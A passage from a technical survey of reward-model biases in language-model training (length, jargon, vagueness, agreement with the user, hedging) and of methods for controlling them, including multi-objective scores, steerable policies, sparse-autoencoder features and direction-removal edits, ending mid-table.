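Wang and colleagues discarded candidates that people wouldn't find undesirable, but their measurements rely on a language model's judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements instead. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers exaggerated each feature in answers to about 100 questions, using RATE's second rewrite to cancel side effects. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice as the standard for four reward models trained on Skywork's data.

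The reward models contradicted the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Some disagreement is expected, because the majority of three people is itself unreliable. If 60% of all raters would prefer one answer, a panel of three will vote for it only 65% of the time, so even a model that always picked the more popular answer would contradict the panel in 35% of such pairs. For jargon and vagueness, however, the models contradicted the majority more than half the time, which noise alone can't explain.

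Overall, the reward models tended to prefer answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less (−0.12). Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges. These chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A search for biases that relies on such a judge could miss a bias toward flattery because the judge may share it.

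### Raters, labels or base model

Preferences like these can come from the raters' own tastes, from coincidences in the answers they compared, or from the base model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' data help to separate the first two. In Skywork's training data, when one of two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. People also preferred lists when the researchers changed only the formatting, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs in only 12.6% of comparisons. The models had learned a real preference of their raters, so anyone who considers it a fault must also object to the raters' judgments.

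In the training data, raters chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less when it was isolated. Technical terms in ordinary answers may come with expertise, which people do value. The reward models also learned to favor the terms themselves, a spurious feature, and relied on them more than the slight imbalance in the training data would suggest.

The preference for vague answers is harder to explain. The link between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in the training labels as in the controlled pairs, so the labels don't obviously explain why reward models favour vague answers so much more than people do. The cause may be the base model or some other property that vague answers share. Training reward models from several base models on the same labels would help show whether the base model is responsible, as it did for agency and communion.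 *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias toward the styles of particular language models, alongside the familiar biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The style bias could be tested in the same way.

How to correct a preference depends on where it came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer contained an exaggerated feature. The rate at which the models contradicted the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not previously favoured lists or agreement more than people did, so the extra training made them favour these features too little.

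Nobody has yet separated the possible causes of the low scores that reward models give to words like "homosexuals". If Christian and colleagues' explanation is right, these words appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones, and removing this imbalance and retraining would raise their scores. If the scores stayed low, the base model would be the next possible cause to examine. But developers often document their training data too poorly for outsiders to check.

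## Controlling a reward model through separate scores

When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models to penalise exaggerated features, the models moved closer to human preferences on vagueness and jargon but further away on lists. A developer who wants one quality to count for less would rather turn down one setting and leave the others alone. Reward models with a separate score for each criterion seem to offer such settings, since anyone can change how much a score counts without retraining the network. Four tests show whether a setting really gives control:

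- **Naming:** the model has a setting for the criterion that the user wants to change.
- **Aim:** changing the setting moves the reward in the intended direction and by the chosen amount.
- **Isolation:** the rewards for other criteria stay the same.
- **Extension:** the user can add a new criterion without retraining the model.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fails all four, because it has no settings at all.

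### From ratings to one score

The best-known reward model with separate scores is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained on ratings instead of choices. They objected that choices discard the strength of a preference, since ratings of 1 and 5 out of 5 produce the same label as ratings of 2 and 3. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for each answer, drawn from these datasets:

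| Dataset | Criteria |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | Safety |
| Prometheus | General score |
| Argilla-Capybara | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | Judge's score |

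Helpfulness appears twice among the 19 scores because 200 people rated the HelpSteer answers and GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback ones, using different rules. A user who wants more helpfulness has to decide which version she means. Four of the scores are overall judgments that aren't tied to a specific criterion.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built the model by freezing an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitting 19 sets of weights to its hidden state, one per criterion. They used ordinary linear regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, and ran it on a CPU. Training on ratings also makes scores comparable across prompts, since raters use the same scale for every prompt.

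Training a policy still requires a single score, so a second, smaller network, the gating network, reads the prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The weights are never negative and add to 1. A prompt that invites dangerous answers should get a large weight on safety, while a maths problem should get a small one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gating network on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen.

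They also had to deal with length. Most of the scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, and since no weight can be negative, any combination of them would have rewarded long answers. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before combining them:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\left[\,r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\,\right]$$

Here r_i is the predicted rating on criterion i, and g_i(x) is its weight for the prompt x. Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback.

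ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also wanted it to be steerable. A developer who found that a score came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length could change the model to use helpfulness alone. But the experiments measured only accuracy on RewardBench, not the effect of changing these weights.

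### Changing a weight

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A gives a detailed dosing plan. Answer B is less detailed but warns her about the combination and tells her to ask a pharmacist. After the length correction, A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With only these two criteria, the rewards are:

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Reward for A | Reward for B |
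|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Moving weight from helpfulness to safety reverses the ranking once the weight on helpfulness falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. A developer can calculate this threshold from the scores before changing anything, which she can't do with an ordinary reward model.

With ArmoRM, she can't simply set the safety weight to 0.6, because the gating network computes new weights for every prompt. She could replace the network with fixed weights, but then safety would count as much for algebra prompts as for medical ones. She could also triple whatever safety weight the network produces and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would become about 0.44 and 0.56, which is enough to put B first.

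A weight also doesn't say how much a criterion influences the ranking. This is clear from *HelpSteer2*, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on the same five criteria as in HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model on it and combined three of the scores:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

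Coherence has 24% of the total weight here. But nearly all the answers were coherent, so the coherence ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.65, about half that of the other two. A typical difference in coherence therefore changes the total by 0.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness and 1.02 for correctness. By this measure, coherence has only 14% of the influence. A developer who wants to choose the amount of influence has to divide each score by its standard deviation first. (The weights weren't anyone's considered priorities either. Wang, Dong and colleagues picked them because they best separated the right answers from the wrong ones on RewardBench.)

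### When criteria move together

Isolation is the hardest test to pass. Suppose that adding a paragraph with no new content raises an answer's predicted helpfulness by 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness, the padding adds 0.15 to the reward. If a developer doubles the weight to 0.6 to get more helpful answers, the padding adds 0.30, so she also doubles the reward for length without changing any setting for it.

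Two scores can also be correlated when each measures only what it should. For example, correct answers tend to be helpful because correctness is part of being helpful. Counterfactual rewriting can distinguish this from a correlation caused by a score responding to the wrong thing, such as length. If a helpfulness score responds only to content, padding an answer should not change the score.

Even an innocent correlation limits what a weight can do. Nvidia's first dataset of this kind, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *HelpSteer*, was meant to stop models from learning to prefer long answers merely because they were long. Its ratings and those of its successor were correlated with helpfulness as follows:

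| Criterion | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If ratings followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.94 would mean that helpfulness and correctness rank two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 89% of the time. Moving all the weight from one to the other would change the order of only about one pair in nine, so adjusting the weights would give a developer very little control.

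The figure for verbosity is more encouraging, since it means people can rate helpfulness almost independently of length. However, a reward model's scores may not be as independent of length. ArmoRM was trained on the first HelpSteer, where the correlation was only 0.26, along with much larger datasets, and most of its scores were still highly correlated with verbosity.

ArmoRM's correction for length has side effects. The total penalty on verbosity is the weighted average of the λ_i, so it changes whenever the weights do. If λ is 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, weights of (0.7, 0.3) give a penalty of 0.45, and weights of (0.4, 0.6) give 0.30. This change is right only if each λ exactly cancels the length bias in its own score, and the correction removes the correlation only on average across one dataset. If long answers score higher on open questions and lower on yes-or-no questions,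 a single λ will be too small for the former and too large for the latter. If the correction is also applied to the verbosity score, it removes that score entirely, so a user who wants longer answers has no weight to raise.

More recent evidence also suggests that criteria overlap inside reward models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed directions in the hidden state for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and compared them by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in a Skywork model with a single score and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. So training on separate ratings doesn't guarantee separate directions. Part of the overlap may come from the method, though. If each direction comes from contrasting better answers with worse ones, all four will contain whatever better answers have in common.

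The overlap can start with the raters. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a good impression on one criterion raises a rater's scores on the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that graded school essays. The raw correlations between criteria were high, at 0.48 to 0.79, but this doesn't prove a halo effect, because students who write well in one respect tend to write well in others. Adjusting for this lowered the average correlation to 0.26. On two sets of essays that people also graded, the language models usually showed a smaller halo effect than the people did. These results are for essays rather than chatbot answers, but they are evidence against the assumption that replacing human raters with language models must make the criteria overlap more.

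*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes a more direct check, called CorrGap. It divides texts into those that people scored similarly on every criterion and those whose scores differed widely, such as an answer that is accurate but rude. It then compares how well a judge's scores match people's in each group. If the judge's accuracy score depends partly on politeness, the match will be much worse in the second group, where politeness and accuracy can differ. A CorrGap near zero means that the judge can score the criterion independently of the others. Developers could run the same check on each of a reward model's scores before relying on the weights.

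### What separate ratings cost

Adding a criterion to ArmoRM takes little computing, since only a linear regression and the small gating network need retraining. Rating thousands of answers is the expensive part. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia hired about 1,000 people through the data company Scale AI. At least three of them rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, and about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. The final dataset contains three people's ratings on five criteria for 21,362 answers, or roughly 320,000 ratings. Having three people pick the better answer for each of the 10,681 prompts would have required only about 32,000 choices.

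Some criteria remained unreliable despite all this work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. A weight on complexity therefore controls a quality that different raters understood differently.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of ratings needed by attaching two final layers to one network. One layer learns from pairwise choices, which are cheap to collect, and the other predicts ratings. Training both together improves the features they share. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the ratings layer's RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 after learning from 20,000 rated answers, compared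 with ArmoRM's 585,000.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average of the separate scores. The proof reasonably assumes that the ratings, taken together, rise with people's overall preference. But the guarantee covers only the average, so correctness could fall while verbosity rises by the same amount. Learning from overall preferences might also push the separate scores closer together, which would make the model more accurate but harder to control. RewardBench wouldn't detect this, because it measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score.

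### Adding named inputs

A developer can also measure some properties herself and give them to the reward model alongside the text, which requires no ratings. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, did this with four properties: the answer's length, whether it refuses, how toxic it is and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. If f is the list of these four numbers and h the network's representation of the text, the reward is:

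$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

The first term is an ordinary reward model. The second gives each named property its own weight, and the third lets a property count for more or less depending on the text.

Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. For the best model, using all four properties raised ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Toxicity alone raised it to 0.80, similarity to 0.79, length to 0.77 and refusal to 0.76.

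These gains are surprising, because the properties barely differ between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of both counted as refusals. That is high for a dataset in which many comparisons concern helpfulness, so the indicator may also be counting answers that aren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the properties matter in combination. But the four separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the 0.10 from using all four together, so the properties' effects seem to overlap.

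The weights φ give a developer less control than they seem to. If she sets the weight on length to zero, she removes only one of three ways length can affect the reward. The network still reads the whole text, so h can carry information about length, and the third term multiplies length by parts of h. Suppose an extra 100 words add 0.3 to the reward through the first term, 0.2 through the second and 0.1 through the third. Setting the weight to zero removes only the 0.2, so the extra words still add 0.4. If she then retrains the rest of the model, the first term may make up the difference. Oprea and Bâra use the named properties to improve and explain predictions, and don't report changing a weight to steer the model.

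New properties are easy to add if a program can measure them, although the model needs retraining to use them. Honesty and tact are much harder to add this way.

### Steering the policy

Changing the weights on a reward model's separate scores does not affect a policy that has already been trained. A developer who wants to offer ten balances of helpfulness and safety would have to train ten policies. Several methods avoid this by making the balance adjustable in the policy itself.

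Rewarded soups (2023) trains one policy for each reward, all starting from the same language model, then averages their network weights in proportions the user chooses. Directional preference alignment, which several of ArmoRM's developers introduced in 2024, trains a single policy on many different weightings of the rewards. Each weighting is stated in the prompt, so the user can change it later without retraining. Both methods let the user specify any criterion that has a reward. With rewarded soups, the user can add a criterion by training one more policy, without retraining the others. But giving brevity half the weight won't necessarily make the combined policy half as brief, because a network's behaviour needn't change in proportion to its network weights.

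Other methods combine models during text generation. *UniARM* (2026) describes an approach in which each criterion has its own reward model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The approach adds a weighted sum of the reward models' log-probabilities for a token to the frozen language model's log-probability. Suppose the language model gives "must" and "could" a probability of 50% each. A reward model for directness gives "must" 80%, and one for caution gives it 10%. With equal weights of 0.5, "must" gets a combined probability of 40%. With weights of 0.8 for directness and 0.2 for caution, it gets 66%. The user can change the weights between sentences, but has to run several models at once.

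*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies using adjustable weights. The researchers tested this on tasks in which a language model has to call software tools, using three settings that each raised a different policy's weight to 0.55. The first setting gave the highest accuracy (31.5%), the second the most correctly formatted calls (98.1%), and the third the longest reasoning, so each weight moved its own measure in the intended direction. However, these three maximum values don't show whether the sizes of the changes were predictable or how much the other measures fell.

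Weights can also fail during training. *GDPO* (2026) found that if one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. For example, a policy may learn the right format within a few steps but make little progress on correctness for thousands, so even a large weight on correctness has little effect. Giving the easy reward only to answers that passed a threshold on the hard objective made the policy's behaviour reflect the weights more faithfully.

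*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the formula for a similar rule, which multiplies the whole reward by correctness:

$$R = C \times \frac{w_c + w_r Q + w_k K}{w_c + w_r + w_k}$$

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the quality of the reasoning and K is conciseness. With equal weights, a plain weighted sum gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with perfect scores for reasoning and conciseness, and 0.33 to a correct answer that scores zero on both. With the formula above, the correct answer still gets 0.33, but the wrong one gets 0, as it would with any choice of weights. The same work also trained a specialist policy for clarity, but dropped it because it was not meaningfully clearer than the starting model, so giving a criterion its own reward may have no effect.

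Users can also ask for a particular score instead of setting a weight. SteerLM, which Nvidia used with HelpSteer2, trains a policy on answers labelled with their scores and then asks it for new answers with chosen scores. In its ideal form, the policy follows this rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{scores}, \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{scores} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

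Suppose the policy would normally write a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and the user asks for a verbosity of 2. If the long answer has a 10% chance of deserving that rating and the short one a 60% chance, the products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the policy should write the short answer 60% of the time. The original SteerLM relied only on the labelled answers and didn't explicitly enforce that new answers had the requested scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues added training towards these adjusted probabilities, which raised the policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot quality, from 8.17 to 8.28. But they tested only one request, with the top score of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The result shows that the answers were good, but it doesn't show that requesting a verbosity of 1 would have made them shorter.

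To test isolation, researchers would need to measure criteria they hadn't tried to change. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) has a suitable design. It trains policies on mixtures of ArmoRM's scores and measures them on five criteria, three of which weren't used in training. It aims to make policies robust to new preferences, but the same measurements would reveal side effects.

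### Fitting the weights to one user

Most users don't know what weight they would put on coherence. A reward model conditioned on a user can estimate the weights from her choices instead. In its simplest form, everyone shares the same scores and each user u has her own weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_i w_{u,i}\; r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose a user prefers answer B to answer A in the ibuprofen example. Her weight on helpfulness must be below 0.57. On another question, she chooses an answer that leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and trails by 0.2 on safety, so her weight must be above 0.33. If she chooses consistently, these two choices place it between 0.33 and 0.57. If she doesn't, developers can fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, which tolerates some inconsistency but needs more choices.

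Movva and colleagues improved their predictions of Community Alignment raters' choices in a similar way. But better predictions don't prove that the weights match the user's reasons. If she cares only about correctness but helpful answers are nearly always correct, the fitted model may split the weight between correctness and helpfulness in any proportion, and the mistake will show up only when she sees a helpful answer that is wrong.

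*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has users state a target level for each criterion. It turns HelpSteer2 into a test of this, with the five ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A language model scores all the candidate answers on a criterion together, several times, and the test measures how well the model can steer towards different targets. Targets can express preferences that weights can't. If three answers differ only in verbosity, with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, no weight on verbosity will put the middle one first. A user can get it by setting a target of 0.5 and taking the closest answer.

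Neither fitted weights nor targets help a user whose preference isn't one of the scored criteria. Suppose a user who dislikes exclamation marks makes a hundred choices between answers. A model with HelpSteer2's five scores can only fit those choices using helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the fitted weights might wrongly favor complex answers. Its developers would have to collect ratings for a sixth criterion or switch to a judge that takes its criteria as text.

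## Reading and editing features inside a reward model

A reward model's hidden state may already encode the presence of exclamation marks, even if nobody collected ratings for them. If developers could find that signal, they could reduce its effect on the reward without collecting ratings. Some researchers look for such signals by breaking the hidden state into thousands of features and then working out what each one responds to. Others choose a property first and look for the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to it.

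### Breaking a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a network keeps track of more properties than it has numbers, so each number helps to represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

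$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\right) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The encoder, W_enc, computes one value for each feature. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the constant b to reduce the squared distance between h and its reconstruction. Only K features can be active for any one text, so the autoencoder reconstructs h best if patterns that recur across many texts get their own features. Researchers hope these patterns match ideas people recognise, such as sarcasm or legal advice, but the loss doesn't require it.

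Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study preference data. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one inside the reward model itself. They built their model, SARM, in four steps:

1. They ran about 50 million short passages of web text through Llama 3 and trained an autoencoder on the hidden states from its middle layer. They used only the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that describe the sentence as a whole rather than single words.
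2. They threw away the layers above the middle one and attached the encoder in their place. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the encoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which 192 stay active.
3. They trained this shortened model on Skywork's preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Training adjusted the lower layers and one weight per feature, but the encoder stayed frozen.
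4. They ran the finished model on the answers in RM-Bench, collected texts that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common.

The reward is a weighted sum of the feature values:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Both SARM and ordinary reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum. In SARM, however, at most 192 terms contribute to the score for any one answer, and many of those terms have descriptions.

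Discarding half the network lowered the benchmark score surprisingly little. With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama, a version cut at layer 14 scored 62.5% on RewardBench 2, and a version with all 28 layers scored 62.9%. The larger SARM scored 73.6%, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. That was the highest score in the comparison, which did not include the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2.

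### Changing one feature's weight

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.001 and an answer activates it at 300, so it contributes 0.3 to the reward. Doubling the weight adds another 0.3 to this answer's reward and doesn't change the reward of answers that don't activate the feature.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with safety. They compared preferred and rejected answers to safety prompts, found the feature most reliably associated with the safe answers, and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the right answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of all the other scores barely changed. They show these distributions but don't report the edited model's accuracy; the 73.6% is for the unedited model.

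The "other scores" include those of harmful answers to safety prompts, pooled with the scores of answers about mathematics and everything else. A rise in the harmful answers' scores alone might not show up in such a large pool. Because the right answers to the safety prompts are all refusals, the feature may respond to refusals in general rather than to safety.

### How far to trust the labels

The examples that Zhang and colleagues print give some idea of how well the labels fit:

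| Label | Weight | One of the texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A remark that an approach makes code easier to reuse and maintain |
| General advice | +0.00076 | The same remark about code |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke in which a bartender calls his customers sausages |
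| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of hacking |

The last label fits well. Both labels might fit the remark about code, since one text can activate many features. But inviting further questions has little to do with ethics, and a developer who raised the ethics feature's weight to get more ethical answers might get more polite endings instead.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not match the concepts people want. They could have checked the labels against new texts, as Movva and colleagues did with theirs.

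*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well unlabelled features match named properties, such as length and confidence. The researchers trained plain sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of reward models and picked the feature that best matched each of several properties. On new data, the average correlation between feature and property was only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when they trained the autoencoder to tie particular features to particular properties. Their autoencoders learned from the differences between preferred and rejected answers, so the figures may not carry over to SARM.

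Another difficulty is that SARM freezes the encoder, which turns hidden states into features, but keeps training the layers that produce those hidden states. The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama, and nothing in preference training encourages the lower layers to keep those features distinct. Training could reduce the loss by making these layers activate the "ethical considerations" feature for any answer that labellers tend to like.

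GPT-4o described the features of the finished model, so its labels should reflect some of this drift. But the printed examples are only a few sentences long. If GPT-4o was given similar snippets, its labels couldn't show that a feature had started to respond to the length of the whole answer.

A reward model's benchmark score doesn't show whether its features are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4%. The pretrained features help, but a reward model can do fairly well with features that started out meaningless.

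### Removing one direction

A linear probe starts from a property that the researcher has already chosen. Fein and colleagues built theirs from pairs of answers that differ in that property, such as a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer. They averaged the final hidden states of each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-} \rVert}$$

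The product p · h then measures how strongly the property shows in a new hidden state. Null-space projection removes that part before the final layer computes the reward:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the edit removes the whole component along p, and smaller values remove part of it.

In a simplified example, a hidden state has two numbers, the first of which grows with the answer's length, and the reward is their sum. A long answer with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 4, and a short one with (1, 2) scores 3. Removing the component along the length direction, p = (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2), so the short answer now scores higher, 2 to 1. Removing only half of that component (α = 0.5) gives both answers a score of 2.5.

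For a reward model with a linear final layer, editing every hidden state this way has the same effect as editing the layer's weights once:

$$w \cdot h_{\text{null}} = \left(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\right) \cdot h$$

In the example, the weights change from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The edit requires no retraining, but its precision depends on how well p isolates hedging. If hedged answers also differ from unhedged ones in politeness, p will contain some politeness, and the edit will remove that too.

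### Wordy and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on a small network called DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they collected wrong and correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 184 and 171 words, and had a language model stretch the correct ones to 477 words on average. They then checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

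| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8 billion) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

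DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and its 83.7% accuracy came from a preference for length. Removing the length direction therefore reduced its accuracy to roughly chance, as it should. The four newer models had the opposite fault and often scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the drop might also come from mistakes the language model introduced while padding the solutions.

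The newer models penalise length in some cases, but their scores still rise with length across the answers in RewardBench 2 (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), perhaps because longer answers there contain more. A developer who looked only at that correlation would conclude that the models favour long answers, and might add a length penalty that worsened their treatment of wordy solutions.

Hedging had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the edit, the penalty was under 2 points for every model, and two models slightly favoured hedged answers.

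The edit also changed how Skywork's Llama-based model scored hedging on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Before the edit, the model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. After the edit, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The edited model scored direct versions higher mostly where it had ranked the answers correctly, a useful distinction that its general bias against hedging had hidden.

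Removing bias directions completely isn't always best. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the reward model favouring high confidence and picking the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model. Removing half of each direction from the Llama-based model left the correlation unchanged. That model's confidence directions apparently carried real information along with the bias.

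All five models also had a position bias, scoring the correct option higher in some places on a list than in others. In multiple-choice questions, the edit reduced this bias significantly for three models but made almost no difference for Skywork's Llama-based model.

Applying the length, hedging and position edits together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical gains were also small for the better models. When the reward models had to choose the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole increase came from DeBERTa, and the other four models barely changed.

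### Sycophancy and style

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. On questions a reward model otherwise got right, it favored a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. They then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing.

On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, this cut the larger Qwen-based model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In maths, the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

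Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is too entangled with useful signals for a linear edit. Part of the problem may be that the edit targets all agreement with the user. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so a reward model that ignores it will lose good suggestions along with bad ones, even if agreement lies along a single clean direction. A useful edit would have to remove agreement only when the user is wrong, which can work only if the model can identify the right answer.

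They place a preference for particular models' writing styles in the same resistant group. To measure it, they compared each answer's probability under one language model with its probability under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but the smallest Skywork model's rewards correlated at 0.37 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

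The evidence that style bias resists a linear edit is weaker. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each bias from the hidden state, removed the direction each classifier used, and trained new ones. For style, the classifiers' ROC-AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Removal worked only a little better for position, which they count among the easy biases, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. Style may still be hard to remove without harm, because an answer's style is difficult to separate from its content.

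### Correcting several biases at once

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons throughout the network instead of one direction at the end. They chose five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and words repeated from the prompt. On 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, their method replaces those neurons' values with their medians. If m stands for these neurons and m* for the medians, the comparison between two answers becomes:

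$$r(x, y_A;\, m = m^*) - r(x, y_B;\, m = m^*)$$

Any remaining gap must come from the rest of the network. In causal inference, this gap is a controlled direct effect, the effect that remains when one pathway is held constant. Most of the neurons identified were in the early layers, which fits the idea that networks detect surface features before they process meaning.

They compared this edit with two older corrections for length on RM-Bench. In its easy part, the better answer is also the more elaborately styled one, and in its hard part it is the plainer one. The results for FsfairX were:

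| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
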